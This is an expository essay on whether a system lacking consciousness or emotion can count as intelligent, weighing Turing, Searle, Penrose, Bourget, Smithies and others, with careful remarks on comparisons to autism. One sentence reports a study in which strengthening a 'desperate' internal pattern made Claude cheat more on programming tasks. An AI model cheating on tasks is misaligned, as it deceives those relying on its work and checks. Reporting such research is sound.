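# Can a system without emotion or consciousness be called intelligent? The arguments, and the comparison with severe cognitive disability

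## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence is the effort to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. Whether doing them makes a machine intelligent is a separate question, which philosophers took up before machines could do much. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test based on written conversation. If a judge cannot tell the machine from a human being, we have reason to call it intelligent. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle objected that a machine could give all the right replies without understanding any of them. Stanford Law School's *Can Machines Think?* presents the two as disagreeing over whether intelligence is a matter of behaviour or of something inner.

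Some scientists and philosophers hold that a computing system without feeling or awareness is not intelligent, however well it performs. Others hold that intelligence is an ability that doesn't require feeling. Defenders of the first view have sometimes likened such a machine to a severely autistic person, a comparison that raises separate questions about autistic and intellectually disabled people.

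### The argument in steps

The first view comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Intelligence requires understanding, or caring about how things turn out.
2. Understanding requires consciousness, and caring requires emotion.
3. A computing system has neither consciousness nor emotion.
4. Therefore a computing system is not intelligent.

Writers tend to rely on one step of the argument and leave the others unstated. The engineer Pentti Haikonen states the first premise: "There can be no intelligence without understanding" (quoted in *The human biological advantage over AI*, 2025). The mathematician Roger Penrose states half of the second. In an interview with Patel (1995), in *The ascendancy of man*, he granted that computers outdo people at many tasks, but said that someone still has to know what the computations mean, and that this understanding "seems to me to require consciousness".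 The version based on caring owes most to the philosopher John Haugeland, who held that "giving a damn" is essential for having a mind, according to Penguin New Zealand's description of a book on his work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* gives an argument that omits the middle step: thought is some kind of conscious experience, machines cannot have conscious experiences, so machines cannot think.

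The four-step argument is valid. If its premises are true and each word keeps the same meaning throughout, the conclusion follows. An opponent must therefore reject a premise or show that a word changes meaning between steps.

Experts are far from agreeing on the third premise. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100, and concludes that nobody knows. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that combines a person's theoretical commitments with a system's observed features to estimate the probability that the system is conscious. For current language models (programs that learn from text to produce text), a sceptic's reading of the evidence gave 0.005 and an optimist's 0.397. When the optimist also put most weight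 on theories based on behaviour and computation, the figure rose to 0.793. As the paper stresses, these figures illustrate how much the assumptions matter and should not be taken as measurements.

The question is what would follow if a system had no experience and felt no emotion, and it can be answered without knowing whether any particular system is like that. Someone who thinks a current language model is probably conscious will reject the third premise for that model but may still accept the first two. The first two premises need testing, and the third is assumed for the sake of argument.

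### Two meanings of "requires"

A claim that one thing requires another can be a definition or a discovery. A triangle requires three sides by definition, so no one could find a four-sided one. Chemists discovered by experiment that ordinary fires go out without oxygen, and they also found flames that burn in chlorine.

In the argument about machines, "requires" can have either meaning. The constitutive claim is that consciousness or emotion is part of what intelligence is. Descartes made a claim of this kind about thought, which he defined as everything in us of which we are conscious, so that an unconscious thinker is a contradiction in terms. The causal claim is that consciousness or emotion is in fact needed to produce intelligent behaviour. Block (1994), in *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, recounts an example of this claim from Searle. Some epileptics who have a seizure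 while driving or playing the piano carry on mechanically, reportedly without any consciousness. Searle infers that consciousness helps to produce flexibility, since the two disappear together.

The causal claim predicts that a system without consciousness will fall short somewhere in what it can do. A single system that does the same work without consciousness would refute it, just as a flame burning in chlorine refutes the claim that every flame needs oxygen. *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness* (2025) challenges the causal claim this way. It grants that consciousness and intelligence are linked in evolved animals, but argues that machines can meet all our cognitive requirements without experience. The constitutive claim makes no prediction about performance, so good performance cannot count against it.

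Haugeland drew a similar contrast when he spoke to Pagondiotis in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. His own complaint about the early language programs was that they did not work, while Searle's was that they would have understood nothing even if they had worked well. Haugeland's example was the sentence "The box was in the pen". A translator knows that boxes do not fit inside fountain pens and thinks of a playpen, but the programs could not find the relevant fact among all the others they stored. Present-day language models handle the sentence easily, so Haugeland's example no longer holds, but Searle's objection is unaffected.

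A capable machine can refute the causal claim only within limits, however. We need an independent reason to think the machine lacks consciousness, because otherwise a firm believer in the claim could take its success as a sign that it is conscious. Success at one task also refutes the claim only for that task. The claim may also be true of people but false of machines. Block compares this to a hydraulic computer, which stops if someone drains the water, even though an electrical computer could run the same computation without water. Similarly, consciousness might perform a function in the human brain that another mechanism performs in other systems.

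In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth says he thinks consciousness and intelligence are plausibly independent in logic and under the laws of nature, but linked in the systems that happen to exist. Regret, for example, unlike mere disappointment, seems to require an ability to reason about the consequences of actions and to decide between competing plans.

Since no performance can refute the constitutive claim, its critics have to ask whether the definition fits the way we use "intelligent" of people and animals, and whether it draws a distinction worth making. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) recommends "thin" definitions, which build in few contested assumptions, so that a link between free will and consciousness has to be established rather than assumed. A defender of the constitutive claim will say that a thin definition of intelligence leaves out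 what is at issue. But the claim's immunity from evidence also limits it, because someone who makes only that claim has said nothing about what an unfeeling machine can or cannot do.

### Consciousness, emotion and understanding

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Schwitzgebel defines the term by examples, such as the sting you feel when you pinch the back of your hand and the experience of humming a tune silently. He contrasts these with the processing that works out an object's shape from the light on your retina, which you don't experience. From here on, "consciousness" without a qualifier means phenomenal consciousness.

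Block uses "access consciousness" to mean the availability of information for reasoning, verbal report and the control of action, whether or not anything is felt. He treats verbal report as the least important of the three uses because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access consciousness too. Chandaria and colleagues think AI systems may already have some degree of it, since these systems can report on some of their internal states and seem to have some control over them.

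Block drew the distinction to expose the mistake of crediting phenomenal consciousness with what access consciousness does. The second premise makes that mistake easy. If understanding a sentence means being able to reason from it and act on it, then understanding requires access consciousness. The third premise would then have to be that machines lack access consciousness, which is far harder to defend than the claim that they lack experience. Anyone who means experience by "consciousness" in both premises must explain why reasoning from a sentence and acting on it sensibly does not already count as understanding it.

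A similar distinction applies to "emotion." A felt emotion is an experience, such as the unpleasantness of fear. A functional emotion is an internal state that performs the functions of an emotion, such as setting priorities or changing strategy, whether or not anyone feels it. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, an essay by Nicole Rust, illustrates the difference with memory. A person who remembers experiences something, but when we speak of a laptop's memory we mean only that it stores and retrieves information.

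There is evidence of functional emotion in machines. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a search inside the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns of activity corresponding to 171 emotion words. In one test, a user reported having taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the stated dose towards lethal levels, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker. When they artificially strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model cheated more often on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. Anthropic adds that none of this shows whether the model feels anything. The third premise is therefore doubtful if it is about functional emotion, so the argument needs to be about felt emotion throughout. But it is not obvious that caring requires felt emotion.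 Haugeland's own example of giving a damn is a scientist's commitment to resolving conflicts between theory and observation, and he describes that commitment in terms of responsibility, without mentioning how it feels.

Understanding is the hardest of these terms to define. In a minimal sense, to understand something is to grasp what it means or why it is so, and not just to produce the right output. People disagree about what grasping involves. On one account, it is a further ability, which people show when they draw inferences, explain, and handle unfamiliar cases. On another, it also requires an experience of the meaning, like the one people have when a proof finally makes sense. The argument's first premise is that intelligence requires understanding, and its second is that understanding requires consciousness. Someone who accepts the first because intelligence plainly requires the ability,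 and the second because the experience is plainly conscious, is using "understanding" in two different senses.

### One chess program, several verdicts

"Intelligent" shifts as well. Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Was it intelligent?

If intelligence is skill at a particular task, Deep Blue was highly intelligent at chess. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) likewise counts a simple program that solves calculus problems as highly intelligent in its narrow domain, though few people would call the program conscious. Seth prefers a broader definition, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By that standard Deep Blue had very little intelligence, because it could only play chess.

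Some researchers in the field were unimpressed by the victory for a different reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the program relied on brute computing force, while they had wanted better judgement about which moves to examine. They were applying a process condition, the requirement that intelligent behaviour be produced in the right kind of way. Deep Blue meets a lenient version of this condition, since for most of a game it worked out its moves rather than looking them up in a table, but it fails a stricter version that requires a player to search as selectively as a grandmaster.

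If the definition of intelligence includes consciousness, and Deep Blue experienced nothing, then it was not intelligent, even if it had won every game it played. Requiring felt emotion gives the same result. Deep Blue did score positions and choose moves it calculated would lead to better scores. One might call this a very limited functional substitute for wanting to win, but hardly anyone supposes that the program minded losing.

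People can agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, because the word is loosely defined. Schwitzgebel observes that a broad enough definition of intelligence includes a flywheel, which stores and releases energy to keep a shaft turning evenly, while a narrow enough one excludes the classic AI programs of the 1960s to the 1980s.

### Autism, intellectual disability and profound autism

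The comparison with a severely autistic person needs its own terms, and using them carelessly affects real people. Autism is a developmental condition that involves differences in social communication together with restricted or repetitive behaviour. Intellectual disability means substantial limits in both reasoning and everyday functioning that begin during development. A low score on an intelligence test alone does not establish it, and impairment from a brain injury in adulthood does not count as intellectual disability.

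Autism does not imply intellectual disability. Many autistic people have no intellectual disability, and many people with an intellectual disability are not autistic.

Profound autism is a proposed and contested label for autistic people who need constant care and have a severe intellectual disability or little or no speech. A person who doesn't speak can therefore fit the label without having an intellectual disability. "Severely autistic" is vaguer. Different speakers may use it to mean that a person has very pronounced autistic traits, does not talk, or has an intellectual disability.

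None of these definitions includes a lack of emotion or consciousness. They cover communication, behaviour, reasoning and the need for care, all of which other people can assess from outside. A diagnosis of severe autism therefore does not show that a person lacks feeling, and anyone who cites such a person as an example of performance without feeling needs separate evidence.

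## The view that intelligence requires consciousness

### Feeling what one writes

On 9 June 1949 the British brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture on minds and machines at the Royal College of Surgeons of England. In *The mind of mechanical man*, Jefferson (1949) would accept that a machine equals a brain only if it could produce a sonnet or a concerto out of "thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by arranging symbols at random, and knew what it had done. He also listed feelings that he thought no mechanism could have, such as pleasure at its successes and grief when its valves fuse. He added that a machine could easily signal such feelings without having them. O'Reilly quotes the passage at length.

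Most people cannot compose a concerto, so Jefferson can't have cared only about the product. He also cared about what caused it, and his process condition is unusually strict because the process has to include feeling. He also treated two inner requirements, knowing and feeling, as one. A system might know that it had written a sonnet in the sense of access consciousness, by keeping a record of its work and reasoning from it, whereas being warmed by flattery, another item on his list, is a felt emotion. And "machine equals brain" is a higher bar than intelligence, since we call some dogs intelligent even though a dog's brain does not equal a human one.

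Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replied that you could be certain a machine thinks only by being the machine and feeling yourself think. By the same standard, you could be certain that another person thinks only by being that person. This is solipsism, the view that one can be sure of no mind but one's own. Turing allowed that it might be the most logical view to hold, but said it makes conversation difficult, since each person will believe that only they think. People usually avoid the argument by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

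Turing also imagined an oral examination of a machine that had written a sonnet opening with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. When the examiner suggests "a winter's day", the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could sustain such answers as an easy contrivance. Current language models can sustain them, but many people still agree with Jefferson.

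Jefferson's defenders can consistently keep their view despite Turing's reply, because the reply is about how we find out whether something thinks, and they can take their claim to be about what thinking is. A doctor may have to diagnose measles from its symptoms, but measles is the infection, not the symptoms. With other people, we also have evidence besides conversation. They have brains like ours and a shared evolutionary history, and they learned the word "grief" in the same kinds of situation as we did. A program that learned the word from text has much less in common with us, so someone could apply the polite convention that everyone thinks to all human beings and still have a reason not to apply it to the program.

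Turing showed that nobody can consistently demand proof of feeling from a machine while accepting other people without it. He accepted that consciousness was mysterious, but he did not think we had to solve that mystery before answering his own question, which was whether a machine could do well in the conversation test he had put in place of "Can machines think?".

### From understanding to awareness

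Jefferson's condition leaves it unclear why intelligence should need feeling. Roger Penrose offers a connection in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), where he holds that intelligence requires understanding and that understanding requires awareness, by which he means the passive side of consciousness. He appeals to how we normally use the words. He thinks it would be odd to call something genuinely intelligent if it understood nothing, or to say that it understood something it was not aware of.

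Penrose has kept to this view as AI systems have improved. According to an automatic summary on TubeGraph of his 2025 interview with the channel mk_thisisit, he said that artificial intelligence has the wrong name, because "Intelligence requires consciousness", and suggested "artificial cleverness". He compared the systems to mathematics students who are clever at repeating what they have learned but do not understand it.

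The students show cleverness without understanding, but they are poor evidence that understanding depends on consciousness, because they are conscious throughout. Their lack of understanding usually shows as a lack of ability, since they can repeat a proof but can't adapt it when the teacher changes the problem. If a machine could adapt the proof, this comparison would give us no reason to say that it lacked understanding, and Penrose would have to claim instead that awareness is part of what the word "understanding" means.

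### The argument from mathematics

Penrose does have an argument that people can do something computers cannot. It starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, exact enough for a computer to check every proof. The British philosopher J. R. Lucas drew a conclusion about minds from the theorem in 1961, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, and tried to cover machines that make some of their choices at random as well as strictly determined ones. Penrose's version, in outline, is this:

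1. Suppose that a computer program could establish exactly the truths about whole numbers that human mathematicians can establish by methods they fully trust. The program's results would be the theorems of some formal system. Call it F.
2. We trust these methods, so we believe that F never proves anything false. It follows that F is consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its denial.
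3. Gödel showed how to construct, from the rules of F, a statement about whole numbers that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. Call this statement G.
4. If F proved G, then G would be false, and F would have proved a falsehood. We have ruled that out. So F cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.
5. We have just established G by reasoning that we trust, and F cannot establish it. So F does not capture everything we can establish, which contradicts the supposition.

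Penrose concludes that no program can reproduce human mathematical understanding. The You On AI Field Guide's *Roger Penrose* describes the mathematician as seeing that G is true through "an act of understanding that transcends the formal system". Penrose then proposes that consciousness depends on physical processes that no computer could simulate, as summed up in the title of his *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*.

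The standard reply to the second step is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true. When F is one of the usual systems of arithmetic, it can prove this too. A person can establish more than F only by knowing that F is consistent. We may have good grounds for believing that a small textbook system is consistent, but the F in this argument would have to describe all the trusted methods of human mathematicians. Nobody has written such a system down, and if someone did, it would probably be too complicated for us to tell whether it was consistent. Our mathematical reasoning might therefore follow a program whose own Gödel statement we could not recognise as true.

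We also don't know that human reasoners are consistent. The German logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that the axioms led to a contradiction. Turing had made a related point against an earlier form of the argument, which was that we give too many wrong answers ourselves to take much pleasure in a machine's mistakes.

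Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that he is concerned with what they can establish in principle. In a 1995 review of *Shadows of the Mind*, the philosopher David Chalmers raised a more fundamental objection. He argued that a reasoner's certainty that its own methods never lead to falsehood can by itself lead it into contradiction, whether or not a program governs its reasoning. If so, we can't conclude anything about programs in particular from the contradiction in the fifth step.

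Even if Penrose is right that human understanding involves something no computer can do, that something need not be conscious, since an unconscious process might also be beyond computation. And his argument shows at most that for each program there is some arithmetical truth it will miss. That is a poor reason to say that a system has no intelligence, especially when AI systems have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

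### Symbols without understanding

John Searle's 1980 argument avoids these difficulties by assuming that the machine performs perfectly. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, though he does not know they are questions. He follows the rules to choose which characters to pass out, and these form answers so good that readers outside take them for a native speaker's. Searle says he would still understand no Chinese. A computer running the same program also handles symbols by their form alone, so it has nothing that he lacks in the room. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

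Many of Searle's critics replied that the man is one component of a larger system, which includes the rulebook and the notes he makes as he works, and that this system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. But this assumes that any understanding inside Searle must be available to Searle. Suppose someone asks him in Chinese whether he is hungry. His written answer will depend on the program, so he could be starving and hand over a note that says he isn't hungry. His sincere report, in English, that he understands no Chinese is much weaker evidence about the system that produced the note than about the English speaker.

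Other critics thought the room lacked contact with the world. They argued that if the program controlled a robot with cameras and limbs, its symbol for a hamburger would have some connection with hamburgers. Searle replied that the cameras would only send more symbols into the room, and the man inside would not know that some of his slips came from a camera or that others moved an arm. He added that these critics had conceded his main point, that manipulating symbols is not enough by itself. They had, but they can still argue that the robot's symbols have meaning. If the meaning of a symbol depends on its causal connections with things, the robot's symbols have those connections whether or not the man inside knows about them.

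The man in Searle's Chinese room is conscious but understands no Chinese, so the thought experiment cannot show that a lack of consciousness prevents understanding. Searle used it to argue against the idea that the right program is enough to give symbols a meaning for whoever uses them. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". Searle regarded the brain as a machine and allowed that another machine with the same causal powers could think, so he did not restrict intentionality to living things. To connect intentionality to consciousness, he needed a further thesis, which he defended in later work, that only a conscious being can have states with a meaning of their own.

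Searle's argument also involves consciousness because he judges whether he understands Chinese by consulting his own experience. He finds no understanding there, but this settles the matter only if understanding is something a person would find by introspection. Anyone who thinks of understanding as an ability will look at what the whole room can do. In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) raise the same disagreement about language models by imagining an open-source chatbot that excels on every benchmark, seemingly without subjective experience. They argue that opponents in the debate over whether language models understand text define understanding differently, and differ most over the role of consciousness.

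### Whether grasping a thought is an experience

The experiential definition needs its own argument, and the philosopher David Bourget has offered one. *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (Bourget, 2015) starts from the fact that people often know something without taking it in. It describes Jane, who has smoked for fifteen years and knows all about the risks, but quits only after a colleague who smokes gets lung cancer. She has learned nothing new about what smoking does to people, but she now grasps what she already knew. Similarly, most of us can learn that the sun's volume is about 1.3 million times the earth's, but we grasp the proportion better when we picture a basketball next to an apple seed.

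Bourget considers two explanations of the difference. According to the inferential theory, a thinker grasps a thought by having it connected in the right way to their other thoughts and intentions, so that they draw the right conclusions and act on them. According to the phenomenal theory, grasping a thought means having what it is about present in conscious experience. A machine without experience might meet the inferential theory's condition but could not meet the phenomenal theory's.

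One of his objections to the inferential theory is mathematical. Suppose we measure how well people grasp a proposition by the share of its logical consequences they can infer. Every proposition has infinitely many consequences and a brain can draw only finitely many, so everyone's share is zero and nobody grasps anything. If we instead count the consequences they could infer if they were perfectly rational, the share is always 100%, and everyone grasps every proposition fully. Neither result is acceptable. However, the objection may prove too much, because examiners can grade a person's French even though it also covers only a finite share of infinitely many sentences.

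Bourget's other objection is that people can draw inferences from a fact without grasping it. He knows that the sun's volume is about 1.412 × 10<sup>18</sup> cubic kilometres, and he can infer that the sun is bigger than his house and would make a bad tennis ball, but he doesn't feel that he grasps how big it is. He says the numeral could stand for a number ten times larger without changing what was running through his mind.

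Bourget states the theory more exactly in a later paper, *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*. As a first approximation, to grasp a proposition at a given moment is to have an experience with that proposition as its content. He does not mean a feeling of sudden insight, which people can have without grasping anything. He also allows for partial grasp. For example, a girl who looks at a scale drawing of the sun and the earth experiences something like the relation between their sizes but does not experience the sun. *Why Mary left her room* (2023) endorses his case against the inferential theory and develops a different experiential account, on which we grasp something by matching what we think with what we experience.

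Bourget acknowledges that little can enter experience in the way his theory requires. He thinks that danger and causes can, but that viruses, electrons and galaxies cannot, and he suggests that the limit lies roughly where our prehistoric ancestors stopped needing to think about things. This makes the theory hard to use against machine intelligence. Physicists' work on electrons is as good an example of intelligence as we have, yet by Bourget's account physicists never fully grasp electrons. He goes further about large numbers, saying that people mostly grasp symbols and rules that let them "emulate thinkers that grasp these facts". Penrose and Searle say much the same about computers. If an accountant's work with large numbers takes intelligence, then intelligence cannot require a full grasp of what one is thinking about.

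He could answer that the physicist grasps something, such as a cause or a shape, and builds on it, whereas a system without experience would grasp nothing. That is a real difference, but its importance depends on what grasping does. It led Jane to act on what she already knew. A machine might act on a known danger immediately, without needing to grasp it first. If so, grasping would make up for a human weakness rather than be part of intelligence itself.

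### Whether an unconscious system could believe anything

In *The mental lives of zombies* (2012), the American philosopher Declan Smithies extends the claim from grasping to belief and reasoning in general. He uses the philosophical idea of a zombie, a creature that functions and behaves just like a conscious person but has no experience. He takes the dominant view to be that a zombie would still have beliefs, because a belief is whatever plays the right causal role in producing behaviour. Ned Block gives the example of Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. We have no idea how to find out whether Data is conscious, but Block would say that Data thinks, because his internal states play the causal role of thoughts.

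Smithies defines belief differently, as a disposition to make conscious judgments, so a belief need not itself be felt. A moment ago you believed that Paris is in France, although you were not thinking about it, because you would have consciously judged it to be true if the question had come up. A zombie never consciously judges anything, so it has no beliefs, and without beliefs it cannot reason. In support, Smithies cites Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that take a deep interest in the weather but cannot move or communicate. They seem to have beliefs about the weather, but a theory that defines belief by its effects on behaviour has to deny that they do.

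A harder case for Smithies is an academic on a hiring committee who sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as domestic ones but votes as if they were worse. Many people would say that her votes reveal what she really believes. Smithies replies that she may have inconsistent beliefs that show in different settings. If she would not judge foreign degrees to be worse in any setting, he says, she does not believe that they are, and her fault is that she does not act on her beliefs.

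Smithies considers the objection that this is only a decision about how to use a word. Conscious judgment and behaviour normally go together, so our ordinary concept of belief may not settle which one matters when only one is present. He answers that belief belongs with rationality, and that only a conscious being can be rational. He prefers this to Searle's argument from intentionality because he thinks there is good empirical evidence of unconscious states that represent things. Raleigh, in *Book Symposium*, discussing a later book by Smithies, asks whether he can accept unconscious representation without also accepting unconscious rationality. Smithies accepts unconscious representation because our best scientific theories include it, and the same kind of reason might support calling a zombie rational. Suppose the best explanation of how a machine finds a fault in an engine is that it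 weighs the evidence and drops hypotheses that the evidence rules out. Smithies would have to say that the machine only seems to weigh evidence, even though the explanation lets us predict what it will do next.

### Pain, colour and general intelligence

The British philosopher David Pearce argues that an unconscious machine's intelligence would not be general, even if it solved problems in mathematics and engineering better than any person. In his view, experiences are part of the world, and a system that had none could not know what agony or seeing red is like. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), Pearce reserves the term "full-spectrum superintelligence" for minds without this gap in their knowledge, and he has used the word "autistic" for minds that have it.

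The Norwegian vision scientist Knut Nordby, who could see no colours, had a small version of the gap. He wrote, in a passage that Bourget quotes, that he had a thorough theoretical knowledge of colour and of the receptors in the eye, but that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours". Pearce can fairly cite him as evidence, since Nordby knew the science and still felt that something was missing. But the gap did not make Nordby unintelligent or stop him from studying vision for a living. Bourget observes that a person without colour vision could well draw more inferences about colours than most people who see them.

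Missing one subject therefore limits what someone can understand, but they can still be intelligent. Pearce can reply that Nordby lacked only colour and could use his many other experiences to form some idea of what he was missing. A machine without consciousness would lack all experience. That gap is much larger, and would include everything people care about for how it feels. But the machine could still understand physics, law and logistics, and know a great deal about experience from the outside, just as doctors routinely treat kidney stones without having had one.

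Pearce also can't establish his conclusion by appealing to the word "general". If general intelligence required acquaintance with every kind of experience, no human would have it, because none of us knows what it is like for a bat to find its way by echoes. Pearce accepts that humans are ignorant of most possible experiences, so people and machines both fall short of his standard and differ only in degree. His argument supports the claim that an unconscious system would have a permanent blind spot, but not that it would have no intelligence, or even that its intelligence would be narrow in the way a chess program's is.

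Pearce's argument is stronger for pain than for colour. Someone who has never felt pain may know every fact about its causes and effects and still not see why it matters. But this is a point about caring, so it supports the view that intelligence requires consciousness only if intelligence includes having the right concerns.

### Intelligence as a faculty of the whole person

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from its departments for doctrine and for culture and education, acknowledges that AI can often match or surpass people in producing text and images, but denies that it can think. According to the note, people wrongly assume that "intelligence" means the same thing in a human being as in a machine. The word refers to performing tasks when applied to a machine, but to a faculty of the whole person when applied to a human being. That faculty involves the body, relationships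 with others and an openness to what is true and good. On this account, Turing's test assesses only whether a system's responses are appropriate, regardless of how it produces them.

The Vatican's note draws partly on Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, who distinguished two ways a single intelligence works. Reason (*ratio*) proceeds step by step to a judgment. Intellect (*intellectus*) is the inward grasp of a truth, which the Vatican says comes before argument and supports it. Bourget's idea of grasping loosely resembles this, though he explains it without a soul. The Vatican adds that human intelligence grows out of a life lived in a body, and that people can learn much from an illness or a sunset that a device working only with data could not.

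By this standard, a computer that had experiences but no body or moral life would still lack intelligence in the full sense, so the note reaches the same conclusion as Penrose from a much broader definition. Some of its supporting claims concern current technology, and better machines could make them false. It says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", for example, and that AI has no physical body, which is not true of a robot that runs on AI. Better machines could not refute the definition itself, but it describes human intelligence, and a critic can accept that description without agreeing that nothing else can be called intelligent.

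Two later Church documents also address the subject. The Vatican's *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026) describes artificial general intelligence as a future technology that could replace "all computational and operational aspects of human intelligence", a phrase that allows for other aspects. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a papal letter on Church teaching, followed and is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican announced it ten days later.

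*Antiqua et Nova* also gives a moral reason for caution about the word "intelligence". It warns that drawing too close a parallel between human intelligence and AI may lead us to value people for the work they can do. It holds that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements and remains intact in people who cannot exercise their abilities, including someone who is unconscious. This is a reason not to rank people by performance, but it is not evidence about what machines lack. If worth does not depend on intelligence, calling a machine intelligent does not lower anyone's worth.

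## The view that intelligence requires emotion

Some writers think that intelligence depends on caring about things, and that knowing about them is not enough. A system without feelings could know that pain exists but would not mind it. Because nothing matters to such a system, they argue, it has no way to decide what is worth thinking about, when to stop thinking or what to do.

### The baby and the network

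The British neuroscientist Susan Greenfield (1996), in *If computers can't feel, they can't think*, described a conference in Tucson at which a speaker presented an artificial network that could tell men's faces from women's and recognise one face from several angles. Nobody thought it was conscious. The speaker had told her that this bothered him, because he couldn't see how consciousness would make the system work any better. Greenfield thought such networks already outdid a very small baby at learning and perception, yet most people believe only the baby has feelings. She concluded that scientists who want to explain consciousness should study the baby's "modest portfolio of crude feelings", and that it was futile to build ever cleverer machines in the hope that feeling would emerge.

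Her argument is about how to study consciousness. The claim that computers can't think appears only in the headline, and the example gives it little support. If the baby feels but can do very little, and the network can do a great deal but feels nothing, then feeling and ability can each exist with little or none of the other. The headline's conclusion requires assuming either that the baby is already more intelligent than the network or that its feelings will make it so. The second assumption is more plausible, since a baby's likes and dislikes lead it to explore. But it is a causal claim about how humans develop, and a machine might develop differently.

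Six months earlier, Greenfield (1996), in *From Socrates to Silicon Chip?*, had pointed out that a dog or a one-year-old child is conscious but would have no chance of passing Turing's test. She also wrote that artificial networks solve problems in ways that make people look Neanderthal, and described a series of learning robots by the biologist Gerald Edelman as increasing in intelligence. When she repeated much of the article in a lecture, *The Brain as a Computer* (Greenfield, 1997), she changed "intelligence" to "sophistication" in that sentence but still spoke of "silicon intelligence" elsewhere. So in the 1990s she was willing to use the word "intelligence" for machines that she did not think felt anything.

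Greenfield's doubts about conscious machines came from brain chemistry. Prozac, morphine and LSD change what people feel by acting on particular chemical messengers. Too little of one messenger, dopamine, in one group of neurons causes Parkinson's disease, in which patients want to move but cannot. Researchers associate schizophrenia with too much dopamine activity in other parts of the brain. Greenfield argued that a programmer could give a simulated neuron dopamine's exciting or damping effect, but that other chemicals have similar effects and the model would lose the differences between them. This difficulty seems smaller than she thought, because a program can track each chemical separately and apply a different rule for it in each region. Even if the rules were accurate, we could not tell from them whether the simulated brain felt anything.

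### Values, understanding and wisdom

Greenfield (2012) came closer to the headline's claim in *The singularity*, a commentary on David Chalmers that offered "reality checks" from neuroscience. Chalmers had argued in 2010 that, unless something prevents it, machines will match human intelligence within centuries and later far exceed it. One of his supporting arguments was that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it on a computer, and that the emulation would have human-level intelligence. According to Awret's (2012) *Introduction*, an overview of the journal issue that included the commentary, Greenfield rejected the first two steps. She held that the brain does not work by computation, and that we can conceive of replacing its neurons one by one with artificial parts but learn nothing useful from doing so. She also thought that consciousness is crucial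 for values, understanding and "wisdom".

Chalmers replied in *The Singularity* that his argument does not depend on treating intelligence as information-processing. Readers can equate intelligence with understanding instead. An emulated brain would then give us a machine with human-level understanding, developers could improve on the method that produced it, and systems with greater understanding could design others with more still. Greenfield had also objected that neurons constantly adapt to new situations. Chalmers answered that a simulation can include this adaptation as well as the neurons, which makes the task larger but not different in kind.

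The reply works against anyone who predicts that machines will never match human understanding, but it doesn't show that a machine could understand without feeling. Chalmers believes that a system organised like a brain would probably be conscious whatever it was made of, so the emulation in his argument would probably have feelings too. Greenfield could accept that the emulation understood and say that it did so because it felt. To refute her, we would need a machine that understands but feels nothing, and a faithful copy of a human brain is unlikely to be one.

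Awret explains that Chalmers distinguishes two approaches to values in AI design. On a "Humean" approach, named after the philosopher David Hume, values are largely independent of intelligence, and designers might build in a fixed measure of success. On a "Kantian" approach, a system can revise its values by reasoning. According to Awret, Chalmers and most AI researchers lean towards the Humean view. If they are right, a machine could pursue a worthless goal with great intelligence. Greenfield might call such a machine unwise, and many people would agree, but we also call some people clever and unwise, so a requirement for wisdom is not necessarily a requirement for intelligence.

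### Deciding when to stop and when to interrupt

A more specific argument starts from what emotion does. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had argued that human thought never quite loses its connection with feeling and nearly always serves several motives at once, and that computer programs showed neither feature. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1967) agreed, and set out to show how a theory that treats thinking as information processing could include both.

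Simon assumed that the brain attends to only a few things at a time and organises its work in a hierarchy, so that each task serves some larger goal. Such a system needs criteria for stopping a task. It can stop when it has reached the goal, or when it has found something good enough, which Simon called "satisficing". For example, a chess program looking for a move that wins at least a pawn can stop at the first one it finds. The system can also stop after a certain amount of time, which he called impatience, or after a certain set of methods has failed, which he called discouragement.

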